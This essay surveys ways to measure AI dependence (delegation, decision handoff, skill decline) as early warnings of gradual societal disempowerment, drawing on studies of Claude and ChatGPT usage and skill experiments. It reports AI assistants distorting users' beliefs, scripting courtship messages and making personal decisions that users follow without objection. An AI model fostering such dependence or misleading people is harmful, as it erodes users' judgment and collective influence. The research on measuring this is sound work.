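# Combining signs of individual dependence on AI into early warnings of societal disempowerment

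## What individual and societal disempowerment mean, and how one might signal the other

Societal disempowerment is a lasting loss of people's collective influence over the economy, culture and the state. Some AI researchers think AI could cause it slowly, without any machine seizing power, and they want some warning. They could look for signs in people's everyday use of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that run these assistants have records of how much people delegate, which choices they hand over and, less directly, which skills they may be losing.

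In one pattern in such records, someone asks the AI what to say to a person they are courting. The AI writes the message, including emoji, and says when to send it. The user sends it unchanged, or nearly so, and immediately asks for the next instruction, fifty or a hundred times in one conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a cluster of conversations like this among users of Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, Sharma and McCain's employer.

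Suppose a million people stopped writing their own love letters and had AI write them instead. That may be sad or harmless, but they could all still vote, strike, change jobs and cancel their newspapers. However, people who get used to asking AI what to say in courtship might come to ask it at work and before an election too, so a measure that detected this habit early would be useful. How strongly a million such people should count as a warning of societal disempowerment depends on what gives ordinary people influence over institutions.

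### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, gives the fullest account of how people could gradually lose that influence. It starts by observing that economies, cultures and states currently give people roughly what they want, and that nothing guarantees this. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, buying, striking and boycotting. But the systems also need people, and Kulveit and colleagues think this need does more to keep them serving people than we notice, because we have never seen it absent.

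In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at around 60 percent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of output, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has pushed them towards public schooling and wider political rights. Even a dictator depends on police officers who could refuse an order. Culture has a cruder safeguard, because an ideology that ruins its believers tends to disappear along with them.

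AI can take over both the labour and the thinking. Earlier machines automated narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones. A calculator did the arithmetic, but a person still had to know which sum was worth doing. AI may do both. If so, a company that keeps humans in every decision will be slower and more expensive than a rival that does not, and states will face the same pressure from other states. This competition can disempower people even if nobody wants that result.

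Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to respond to them. Kulveit and colleagues' main historical evidence is the rentier state, which lives on oil revenue or similar income instead of taxing its citizens. Its citizens participate less in politics, and the government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would be in a similar position. Sharing the profits with citizens would not obviously help, since they would depend on the state for income while the state no longer depended on them. The argument relies heavily on this comparison, which is imperfect because oil states still employ human soldiers and clerks. They are evidence of what happens when a state needs people less, but only weak evidence of what would happen if it didn't need them at all.

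Societal disempowerment is harder to measure because it need not look bad. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich, or get richer, while their share of economic decisions shrinks. In a simplified projection in their paper, wages first rise and then collapse before automation is complete, so wage data would look good for a while.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of getting it back. Dependence on AI does not necessarily lead to permanent disempowerment. An early warning is useful only when people have started to lose influence but can still recover it.

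### What can happen to one person

Sharma and colleagues needed a definition that they could apply to a single conversation. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that

1. the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate,
2. the person's value judgments are inauthentic, meaning untrue to the person's own values, or
3. the person's actions are misaligned with those values.

Their example is a resident deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An AI might persuade the resident that the land is degraded scrub when it is a forest with endangered species. The resident might instead know the facts but adopt, without quite noticing, the AI's view that economic needs should come first. Or the resident might know the facts and want to keep the forest, but ask an AI to draft a public comment to save time, and the comment might fail to express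 that position.

A chat transcript rarely contains enough to establish any of this, because it mostly leaves out people's values and what they do later. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measure disempowerment potential, a feature of a conversation that could lead to situational disempowerment, whether or not it does. They compare it to a visit to the doctor, where the potential exists because the doctor controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness. Whether the patient ends up worse off depends on how the doctor uses that control.

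Situational and societal disempowerment differ in more than scale. Sharma and colleagues take a person's situation as given, so a prisoner who understands the prison and acts on their own values counts as empowered within it. By that standard, a whole population could be situationally empowered and control nothing. The reverse also seems possible, since a country full of people who rely on AI to write their love letters can still vote its government out. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom (Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud) also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, acknowledge that the societal scenario could occur with or without much situational disempowerment.

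Individual disempowerment could lead to societal disempowerment through competition. Before AI competes with people directly, Sharma and colleagues expect teams of people and AI assistants to compete with people working alone. If the teams win because they are faster, and their work carries values that their human members do not hold, then more and more of what an economy and a culture produce will diverge from what anyone wanted. The forest comment is a small example of this. A thousand such comments would misinform a planning authority about what residents think, and the authority would act on them, whereas a thousand scripted love letters would not influence an institution in a comparable way. So it matters a good deal where the signals come from, and Sharma and colleagues found the highest rates of disempowerment potential in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

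### Three signals

Delegation is the simplest trace of dependence. A shop manager who sends ten emails to suppliers each week, and now has an AI write seven of them, has a delegation rate of 70 percent for that task. The rate doesn't show who decided what to ask the suppliers for.

Decision handoff means letting an AI make a choice rather than carry out one the person has already made. A tenant hands off a decision by pasting in two listings, asking the AI which flat to take and signing for that one. If the tenant has already picked a flat and has the AI draft the letter to the landlord, they have delegated only some writing. The distinction is less clear in practice, because drafting a letter involves many small decisions, such as its tone and what to leave out, that the tenant didn't mean to hand off.

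Skill decline is a fall in what a person can do without AI. For example, a bookkeeper who once reconciled a month's accounts alone can no longer do so when the AI is down. The definitions in *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction, help distinguish this from cognitive offloading, which is the use of an outside tool to spare one's working memory and happens as soon as one opens the tool. Deskilling is a gradual loss of mastery that shows only when the tool is gone. Whether offloading reliably leads to deskilling is unsettled. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), durable skill loss from reduced practice "remains an open empirical question". *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) presents its findings as cognitive evidence for gradual disempowerment, which seems premature. Even a well-measured drop in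 someone's unaided work is evidence about that person, and several steps separate it from a loss of influence over a government.

The courtship case contains delegation (the AI writes) and decision handoff (the AI picks what to say and when). Skill decline is a guess. The machine-written summary of those conversations describes users as not developing any independent capacity to communicate, but nobody tested how well they communicate without the AI.

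### Indicators, indexes and alarms

A measurement on one person, conversation or session is a signal. An indicator is a figure for a population, computed from signals or from other statistics, such as the share of adults who let an AI make a financial decision in a given month. A composite index is one number made by scaling, weighting and combining several indicators. In its simplest form,

index = w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + w₃I₃,

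where each I is an indicator rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and the weights w add up to 1.

With equal weights, a society that scored 0.9 on delegation, 0.5 on decision handoff and 0.1 on skill decline would have an index of 0.5, the same as a society that scored 0.5 on all three. Yet people in the first society would delegate nearly everything and have kept their skills, while people in the second would have lost a fair amount of both practice and ability. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission, 2008), the standard manual, warns that an index can hide a serious failing in one dimension. It also requires a model to justify combining the measures. For disempowerment, that model would have to specify how many lost skills weigh as much as one surrendered decision, and no one appears to have validated an answer.

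Economists have the most practice with the separate question of timing. The *Global Business Cycle Indicators Project* of the Conference Board, a business research group, maintains three indexes. Historically, the leading index has turned before the economy as a whole, the coincident index at about the same time, and the lagging index afterwards. As a sign of recession, the Conference Board prefers to see a fall of about 2.5 percent in the leading index, together with declines in most of its ten components. Newspapers often announce a recession after three consecutive falls in the index, a rule the Conference Board rejects as too simple. It calls false signals "inevitable" even with its own preferred test.

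Economists call an indicator "leading" if it turned before past recessions, and they have many recessions to check it against. No society has yet been disempowered by AI, so it is still a hypothesis that delegation to AI would rise before disempowerment. It could also lag: employers might cut staff first, leaving the remaining workers to rely on AI because they have fewer colleagues to ask. The OECD manual excludes leading indexes because they rest on quite different statistical methods from the indexes it covers. A single number meant both to summarize a society's condition and to give early warning would therefore have to draw on both kinds of methods.

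### From signal to response

Suppose a country wants to track whether people are handing their personal finance decisions to AI. Software reads chat records and flags a conversation when the user asks an AI where to put their savings and then reports having followed its advice. Treating the flag as a signal of dependence assumes that the user let the AI decide, but a saver who had already made up their mind and wanted a second opinion would look much the same.

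The statistics office then turns the flags into an indicator, the share of adults who do this each month, which rises from 10 to 20 percent in a year. This step works only if the people in the records resemble the people who aren't in them, and if the combined figure still reflects what made each case worrying.

The next step is an alarm rule, which specifies in advance which values trigger a warning, such as a rise of five points within a year. Using this rule means assuming that handoff rises before collective influence falls, that the two are connected, and that five points is about the right threshold. Kulveit and colleagues list where such thresholds lie as an open research question.

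The last step, from alarm to response, requires someone who is still able and willing to act. Kulveit and colleagues are doubtful, because the companies that gain from replacing people will also gain the means to shape policy and public opinion. The capacity to respond may therefore shrink as the indicator rises. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this implausible, arguing that scenarios of gradual disempowerment contain only feedback that makes matters worse and depict societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real societies quarrel, organise and resist. If people react to what they believe is coming, as depositors do in a bank run, then publishing a warning will itself affect what happens next.

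### Four views and the questions between them

One approach is to count usage, because large and prompt records already exist. Another is to test people with the AI switched off, since only performance can show which skills they have kept. A third is to measure institutions rather than users, on the ground that influence over institutions is what is at risk. The sceptical view is that heavy use may not be a loss of power. The online post *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of a world where AI writes everyone's code, which many people would regard as a gain.

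The disagreement is largely about whether individual losses add up to a societal one. Counting usage and testing people both rely on this being true, while measuring institutions does not. It is also unclear whether usage records from one company's customers can represent a population that includes people who use a rival product or none. Figures on institutions measure the loss that matters most directly, but for that reason they may change only after much of it has happened, perhaps too late for an early warning. Once governments and companies had reasons to push any of these numbers up or down, it would be subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its meaning when people are rewarded for changing it.

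## The case for counting delegation in usage records

Few people could say how many of last month's emails they wrote themselves, or how often they asked an AI what to do and then did it, so a survey would mostly collect guesses. The companies that run AI assistants have records of the conversations. There are so many that even rare behaviour turns up in large numbers, and more arrive every second.

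The best argument for using these records is that they could show a change earlier than labour statistics, which register it when an employer cuts a job or a wage. Long before that, a worker may have handed AI one task after another while keeping the job and perhaps getting a raise. Pay could still look healthy at this stage, as it does in Kulveit and colleagues' projection. The records would lose their advantage if delegation lagged behind job cuts.

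Usage responds to events within a day. Anthropic now samples some of its traffic continuously for the Anthropic Economic Index, its series of reports on how people use Claude. The June 2026 report, *Cadences*, shows that conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and that they dropped sharply on 16 April. This was an easy test because everyone knew the date in advance, whereas a slow loss of influence would have no deadline. Analysts would also have to remove regular cycles from the daily data before looking for a trend. For example, personal matters make up around 35 percent of conversations on weekdays and just under 50 percent at weekends.

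A better example of an early sign is the spread of agents, AI systems that carry out many steps on their own after one instruction. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) describes a study by OpenAI and three American universities of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. Among active users at outside organisations, the share using Codex rose from just above zero in August 2025 to around 17 percent by June 2026. An annual survey could easily have missed most of that rise. Codex produced 99.8 percent of the text that OpenAI's own employees got from the company's products, compared with 16.5 percent for individual customers. The study treats the employees as a preview of what others might do once cost, access and training are no longer obstacles. They may be a poor preview because they build the product, but a labour survey would not have provided one.

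### Rating a conversation

Counting agents doesn't show whether anyone has given up something that matters to them. Sharma and colleagues made the most thorough search for this in the conversations themselves. Their method has four stages, and AI models do nearly all the reading.

In the first stage, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discards conversations with no bearing on disempowerment, such as requests to debug a program or look up a definition. It keeps unclear cases. It also discards conversations in which the user wants to do harm, because Sharma and colleagues don't think an AI should empower that user. They started with a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations on the Claude.ai website from 12 to 19 December 2025. The screening left 110,233, about 7 percent.

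A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rates each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three of them cover disempowerment potential:

- reality distortion potential, where the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs,
- value judgment distortion potential, where the user lets the AI decide what is right or good,
- action distortion potential, where the user hands over actions or decisions that involve personal values.

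On the action scale, someone who asks "should I send this now?" gets a mild rating. Someone who regularly asks what to do about significant matters gets a moderate one, and a severe rating requires handing over many decisions in several areas of life. When a conversation rates moderate or severe, the model also checks for signs that the potential disempowerment actually happened, which Sharma and colleagues call actualized disempowerment. For example, a user might report having confronted a supposed conspirator or regret a message the AI wrote.

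In the third stage, Opus summarises what the user and the AI did in each conversation. In the fourth, software groups similar summaries into clusters, and a model describes each cluster using typical phrases instead of real quotations. The researchers can study patterns this way without reading private conversations. The courtship case is one of these descriptions. If the rate of severe ratings doubled in a future month, the clusters would help researchers find out whether the cause was medical advice, astrology or something new.

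To check the ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 ratings. Opus matched these exactly 74 percent of the time and came within one level 96 percent of the time. Coming within one level is a lenient test, because a model that always answered "mild" would pass it for every rating except "severe". Sharma and colleagues also ran the full ratings on 5,000 conversations and found that the screening would have discarded about 12 percent of those with moderate or severe potential. The method is accurate enough for finding patterns, but errors of this size can distort counts of rare events.

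### What one week of conversations contained

Severe cases were rare. Severe reality distortion potential, the most common of the three, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. A study of 2,000 conversations would have found only one or two cases, so a sample as large as 1.5 million was useful. Even at this rate, many people could be affected. Sharma and colleagues calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

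Actualized reality distortion appeared in 0.048 percent of the sampled conversations (roughly 720) and actualized action distortion in 0.018 percent (roughly 270). Sharma and colleagues found no actualized distortion of value judgments. They reasonably regard these rates as lower bounds, since a person who regrets sending a message has little reason to come back and tell the AI. Most people who had adopted a false belief still held it when the conversation ended.

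The action scale is the closest of the three to decision handoff, and action distortion may be the most common problem at moderate levels. Sharma and colleagues clustered 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe action distortion potential, compared with 7,200 for reality distortion. In most of the 13,172, the AI wrote complete scripts or made the choice itself. Users seldom objected and typically came back with each new decision. The decisions did not usually become weightier as the conversation went on, whereas the claims in conversations that distorted beliefs tended to grow more elaborate.

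About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with roughly 5 percent of those about health, 5 percent of those about society and culture, and less than 1 percent of those about software development. A warning system for societal disempowerment should probably give the most weight to conversations about society and culture, even though the rate is higher for relationships, because people form views about institutions and public figures in those conversations.

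Software made up around 40 percent of all conversations, so the overall rate of worrying conversations depends heavily on how many programmers are in the sample. Suppose that out of 100 conversations, 40 are about software and 2 of the other 60 are worrying. If half of the software conversations move to a separate coding tool, the rate rises by a quarter, from 2 in 100 to 2 in 80, even though the remaining people behave as they did before.

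Sharma and colleagues also rated four amplifying factors, conditions that might make disempowerment more likely but are not disempowerment themselves. The first is authority projection, where a user treats the AI as a superior, sometimes addressing it as "Master". The second is attachment, such as regarding the AI as a romantic partner. The third is reliance and dependency, where a user struggles to function without the AI. Some of these users asked it whether to shower or eat first. The fourth is vulnerability, where a user is in crisis or under severe stress. About one conversation in 300 contained signs of severe vulnerability.

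As each factor became more severe, both disempowerment potential and signs that it had been realised generally became more common. Sharma and colleagues measured the factors and disempowerment in the same conversation, so their data can't show whether factors such as dependence come before distorted decisions and could serve as still earlier warnings. Someone might start to depend on an AI because its scripts had already worked.

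### The rise during 2025

One week in December is too short to show a trend, and Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. To look for trends, Sharma and colleagues used conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. They applied the same ratings to 563,612 of these, about 43,000 for each month from October 2024 to October 2025 and fewer for November.

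Moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common over the period, rising sharply around June 2025 but staying below 10 percent. The amplifying factors also rose, especially vulnerability. Signs of actualized disempowerment increased during the summer, then fell towards the end of the period.

The overall rate rose partly because people rated more conversations on high-risk subjects, such as mental health and personal relationships. Programmers leaving the sample would raise it in the same way. However, the rates also rose within the high-risk subjects, so a change of subject can't explain the whole increase.

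Several other explanations remain. Users' lives might have become harder, though Sharma and colleagues doubt that this would happen so steadily across a whole population. Users might have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles. The mix of users who rate conversations might also have changed. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer users click thumbs down on a broken answer, so conversations about personal crises make up a larger share of the rated conversations. Looking within one subject doesn't solve this problem, because the mix of raters can change there too. Users also tended to rate conversations with disempowerment potential more favourably than others, so the count could have been affected if users began to reward good answers more often.

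New models may also have contributed to the increase. It roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it continued over several months, and a change caused only by new models should have been more abrupt. Sharma and colleagues think the increase probably had several causes and don't attribute it to any one of them.

An indicator needs a trend measured in random samples. The December study used a random sample but can't show a trend, while the trend in the study of rated conversations doesn't come from a random sample. Anthropic could probably fix this by applying Sharma and colleagues' ratings every month to the conversations it already samples continuously for its economic reports.

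### Automation and autonomy

The Economic Index counts delegation whether or not it harms anyone. Since early 2025, Anthropic has sorted conversations into automation, where the user hands over a task, and augmentation, where the user learns from Claude, gets feedback or works through a task with it. The clearest form of automation is the directive conversation, in which the user gives an instruction and Claude completes the task with little back-and-forth. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) compared three samples from the Claude.ai website.

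| Share of conversations | January 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 56% | 47% | 52% |
| Automation | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| Directive (part of automation) | 27% | 39% | 32% |

In August it looked as if people were rapidly handing over whole tasks. Suppose a government had decided in January to issue a warning if directive conversations rose by ten percentage points within a year. It would have issued the warning in August, but by November the rise had shrunk to five points. Anthropic thinks the underlying trend is still towards automation and that the August figure exaggerated its speed. It also suggests that new features, such as creating files and remembering earlier conversations, may have encouraged people to work more collaboratively. If so, an ordinary product update changed the indicator by several points.

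Businesses can also connect their own software to Claude, and automation dominates there. Office and administrative work, such as processing documents and managing email, grew by three percentage points between August and November 2025, to 13 percent of this traffic. These records may be more informative than chats for assessing the argument that institutions will stop needing people. A firm whose software sends every invoice to Claude might need fewer clerks, but there would be no chat between a clerk and Claude to rate for dependence.

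By June 2026 Anthropic had a finer measure of how much Claude decided for itself, on a scale from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Building a website, for example, involves many more choices than translating a document, which leaves little to decide. Claude's autonomy averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming, than in ordinary chats and Cowork, its agent for general office work.

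About a third of the 0.37-point gap arose because people used Claude Code to produce different things, and the rest because they delegated more when they wanted the same kind of output. When the output was a blog post, for example, the median chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human instruction. The gap was still 0.26 points when Anthropic compared only conversations that used its Sonnet models, so better models don't fully explain it.

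Product design seems to influence how much people delegate. Some of the difference may also reflect who chooses which product, because Anthropic compared conversations rather than following the same people across tools. Either way, an indicator based only on chats would miss the people who delegate most, and it might fall as they moved to agents.

### Who makes the decisions

A person can delegate a great deal of work and still make every important decision. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is the most direct attempt to separate delegating work from delegating decisions. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and classified each as made by the person or by Claude. It also separated planning decisions, about what to do and when it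 is finished, from execution decisions, about how to do it.

A lawyer, for example, might want a script that finds missing clauses in a folder of contracts. Choosing which clauses to look for is planning, and choosing the programming language is execution. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions.

People's share of planning decisions is the closest measure of decision handoff in the usage records, and a steady fall in it would be more worrying than a rise in the amount of work they delegate. This share is still a crude measure, because the lawyer could make seven out of ten planning decisions and leave Claude the most important one, such as whether a vague clause counts as missing.

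Anthropic also measured how much work Claude did after each instruction, but the results make this amount hard to use as a sign of dependence. Claude took about 16 actions per instruction, such as reading a file or running a command, when it made most of the planning decisions, and about eight when users kept control of execution. In this comparison, Claude did more when users delegated more. But Claude also took about 12 actions per instruction for users whom the model rated as experts in the task, and only five for novices, because experts knew what to ask for and could safely ask for more at once.

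The experts also got better results. Novices had a success that the record could confirm, such as a passed test, in 15 percent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or higher. In sessions that ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. An indicator that only counted actions per instruction would rank the most capable users among the most dependent.

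*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked at both the importance of tasks and who led the work, across a much wider range of subjects. The researchers, from Stanford's Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab, studied 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from 25 April to 9 May 2026. Anthropic ran the analysis and gave them only aggregate results, but they chose the questions and drew their own conclusions.

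They graded each task by how hard its outcome would be to undo, how many people it would affect and how much damage a mistake could do. Personal notes were "ephemeral", an internal report "operational", a delicate email to a client "consequential", and a regulatory filing "high stakes". Of the conversations with a task to grade, 44 percent were consequential and 12 percent high stakes, 56 percent in total. Anthropic (2026), in its account of the collaboration, reported this as over half of Claude conversations, which is too high because 34 percent of conversations had no task to grade. About 37 percent of all conversations had a consequential or high-stakes task, which is still a lot of important work.

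People can bring an important task to an AI without letting it decide. Shao and colleagues used a five-level scale of human agency, from the AI acting alone to complete human control, and found that the person led and the AI assisted in 72 percent of conversations. The AI worked alone or with minimal human input in 18 percent. That share was highest for slide presentations, at 59 percent, and only 5 percent for personal medical guidance.

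People were also more careful when more was at stake. They used Claude's output unchanged in 21 percent of conversations about ephemeral tasks and 13 percent of those about high-stakes tasks, which is reassuring. But they reworked the output less often in conversations about high-stakes tasks, the top of the scale, than in those about consequential ones (52 percent versus 60 percent), and more often asked for explanations instead. Shao and colleagues worry that human oversight might be weakening where it matters most. People facing a legal filing may instead want to understand it before they change it.

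These results are difficult to combine with those of Sharma and colleagues because a long conversation can be a sign of either engagement or dependence. Conversations about high-stakes tasks were nearly twice as long as those about ephemeral ones, and Shao and colleagues treat this as a sign that people were more engaged. The courtship conversations were among the longest, and their length was a sign of dependence. A user who asks a hundred times what to say next is taking part constantly but deciding very little. Any indicator based on conversation length would first need to separate these cases.

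### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Nearly all of these figures describe people who use Claude. OpenAI publishes the largest body of comparable data, on ChatGPT, which has more than a billion users. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers a sample of messages from July 2024 to September 2026 and divides them into three kinds. In "asking" messages, the user wants information or clarification. In "doing" messages, the user wants ChatGPT to produce something or perform a task. In "expressing" messages, the user shares views or feelings without seeking either.

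The share of messages classed as "doing" is roughly a delegation rate. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that, in data up to June 2025, 49 percent of messages were "asking" and 40 percent "doing". OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) adds that messages at work are more than twice as likely to be "doing" as messages outside work, where "asking" is the largest category. Similarly, Anthropic's data show that people use Claude to produce documents mostly for work and coursework, and turn to it for explanations and recommendations in their personal lives.

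OpenAI's categories are less useful for tracking how often people hand decisions to AI. OpenAI would class a tenant's message as "asking" if it lets ChatGPT pick a flat, and as "doing" if it only has ChatGPT write to the landlord. A country where people increasingly let AI choose for them could therefore appear to be moving from doing to asking, and so becoming less dependent. The figures also leave out Codex and accounts managed by organisations, so they miss much of the heaviest delegation.

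*Atria Dawn* (2026), a developer's report on the AI system of that name, offers some further support for the division between planning and execution. It includes a study of how the developer's own researchers use AI. They used it in 713 of 739 tasks (96.5 percent). They mostly delegated execution and reporting, such as fixing failed experiments and summarising results, and seldom delegated the choice of what to study. The records cover just 22 people, all of whom build AI, so they are weak evidence about anyone else, but they do suggest that the pattern in Claude Code is not limited to one company's product.

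Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have published a comparable count of disempowerment potential. OpenAI or Google could run the same analysis on their own conversations, because Sharma and colleagues have released their prompts and rating scales. Sharma and colleagues expect the results to differ considerably between companies, since the models behave differently and attract different users. For now, the evidence for counting delegation is much broader than the evidence for counting disempowerment.

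### Actions, other conversations and ability

Even a perfect rating of every conversation would miss much of what matters, because the record usually ends before the user acts. A person may copy an AI's letter word for word, then rewrite it before sending it or never send it at all. Anthropic doesn't know whether people use or throw away the code from a Claude Code session.

A single conversation also shows little of how a person uses AI. Someone who asks for advice once about a job offer, once about a rash and once about a quarrel with a sister might get three mild ratings or none. If the same person asks about every decision, the pattern is visible only across conversations, and neither company can see all of it if the person uses Claude for some decisions and ChatGPT for others. Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts. Companies can connect several sessions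 by the same person, as Anthropic did for about 9,700 people who answered a survey, but doing so routinely would mean tracking individuals' dependence, which many users would dislike.

The hardest thing to tell from usage records is whether the user could have done the task alone. Suppose two bookkeepers each ask an AI to reconcile a month's accounts. One could do it herself but wants to go home early, while the other has lost the ability. They may type the same request, accept the same answer and get the same rating for delegation. Anthropic's ratings of expertise might distinguish them if one gave more precise instructions, but precise instructions show only how well a person works with the AI. To find out which bookkeeper has lost the skill, someone would have to test them both without the AI.

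## The case for testing what people can do without AI

A simple test would be to give each of the two bookkeepers a month's accounts containing a few discrepancies, switch off the AI and count how many each finds.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) gives the most careful argument for testing what people can do without AI. Fan separates what a person produces with help from what the person can do alone. K₀ is the person's unaided ability before a period of AI use, K₁ is that ability afterward, and the change in skill is ΔK = K₁ − K₀. Usage records contain the output and rough clues about who did the thinking, but neither K₀ nor K₁. If a bookkeeper's reports improve while her unaided ability falls, the records will show only the improvement. Fan argues that existing data can't show whether this is happening to whole populations, and doesn't claim that it is.

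Fan also has a historical reason to care about ΔK. When machines displaced workers in the past, the next generation learned the skills the new economy needed, so education was the main way societies recovered. Figures on unaided ability would therefore be some evidence of whether people could still regain lost influence, although whether losing a particular skill matters is a separate question.

A low score can have different causes. A bookkeeper with twenty years' experience may have lost the skill since she began giving the work to AI, while a trainee who has used AI since his first day may never have acquired it. They could get the same score, and only an earlier test would distinguish them. A third bookkeeper might score perfectly but no longer trust herself, and so check all her work with AI. A skills test would not detect this loss of confidence unless the examiner also asked how well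 she expected to do.

Strictly, only the first bookkeeper lost skill, since the trainee had none to lose. But once trainees replace the experienced bookkeepers who retire, the profession will be less able to work without AI, even if no individual got worse.

### Experiments that take the AI away

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied the trainee's problem in experienced programmers. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library new to them. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could write the full solution to both tasks on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz about the library without using AI.

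The AI group scored 17 percent lower. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, a large effect for a session of about half an hour. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary between people, and researchers use it to compare results from different tests.) The AI group did not finish significantly faster. According to Engineer's Codex, a software newsletter, the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers need this skill to check what an AI has written.

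Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI group into six patterns of use. Programmers in three patterns tended to ask for explanations or ask only about concepts, and they averaged 65 to 86 percent on the quiz, compared with 24 to 39 percent for those in the other three. However, the group had only 26 people, so each pattern had about four on average. The programmers also chose how to use the AI, so the more curious ones may have both asked better questions and learned more.

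The quiz covered concepts that the programmers had used minutes before, as Anthropic notes in its summary of the trial, so it can't show what they would have remembered a month later. Shen and Tamkin also told everyone to finish as fast as they could, which probably encouraged the AI group to copy answers. Many employers give the same instruction, so this may make the trial more realistic, but it makes the result a poor guide to what happens when people use AI to learn.

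*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* has larger samples and also measures whether people give up. In the first of its three experiments, 354 Americans worked through 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first twelve. It already had the problems and solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the AI without warning. On the last three problems, the AI group solved 57 percent, compared with 74 percent for people who had worked alone throughout. The AI group also skipped more problems (20 percent versus 11 percent), even though there was no penalty for wrong answers.

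The paper acknowledges a flaw in this experiment. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass that screen by copying the AI's answers. The screen removed 43 people from the control group and only 6 from the AI group, so the comparison was partly skewed by weak members who remained in the AI group but had been removed from the control group.

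In the second experiment, the researchers recruited 667 new people and screened them with three easy problems before anyone had access to AI. The gap in the share of problems solved shrank from 0.45 standard deviations in the first experiment to 0.20, or 71 percent versus 77 percent. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The second result is more reliable, and it amounts to about six fewer problems solved out of every hundred.

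Scores also varied widely within the AI group. The 61 percent who said they mostly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the test problems, while those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 percent. This gap doesn't show that asking for answers lowered scores, because the people who did so may have differed from the others to begin with. People in the AI group who never used the AI solved 89 percent, compared with 77 percent for the control group, which had no access to it. Both had worked without AI, so at least some of the difference between them probably comes from the kind of person who ignores an available AI.

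People don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes. The AI group had less practice, and some of its members may have been annoyed at suddenly losing a convenient tool. The experiments are good evidence that AI can reduce effort and practice in the short run, but weak evidence that it causes lasting skill decline.

The best-known evidence on the loss of an established skill comes from Polish endoscopists, doctors who use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) report that when these doctors worked without AI, they found growths less often after their clinics introduced it than before. The doctors already had the skill, so this is a better test of skill decline than a half-hour session with an unfamiliar library. But the evidence is correlational, as *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* points out. A change in the patients or in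 the doctors' workload could also have lowered the rate.

### When AI helps people learn

Other experiments found no harm, or found that people learned more with AI. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) tested beginners who had learned to program with Codex, an early code generator. When tested without Codex, they did as well as beginners who had learned without it. A week later they did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

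Fan reviews several trials that show how much the type of help matters. Bastani and colleagues gave about a thousand high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48 percent better in practice than students without AI, then 17 percent worse in an exam without it. Students with a version of the tutor that gave hints instead of solutions did 127 percent better in practice and had no detectable deficit in the exam.

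Counting conversations would classify both groups of students as heavy users of AI. Rating each conversation might distinguish them, since one tutor gave answers and the other gave hints, but someone would still need the exam results to interpret that difference.

In a supervised trial with 211 students, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an AI assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. The students who gained most had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access. Kumar and colleagues had 968 adults practise responding with empathy while an AI gave them feedback, and the adults improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. By contrast, Barcaui found that students who had studied with a chatbot scored eleven percentage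 points lower than other students on a surprise test 45 days later.

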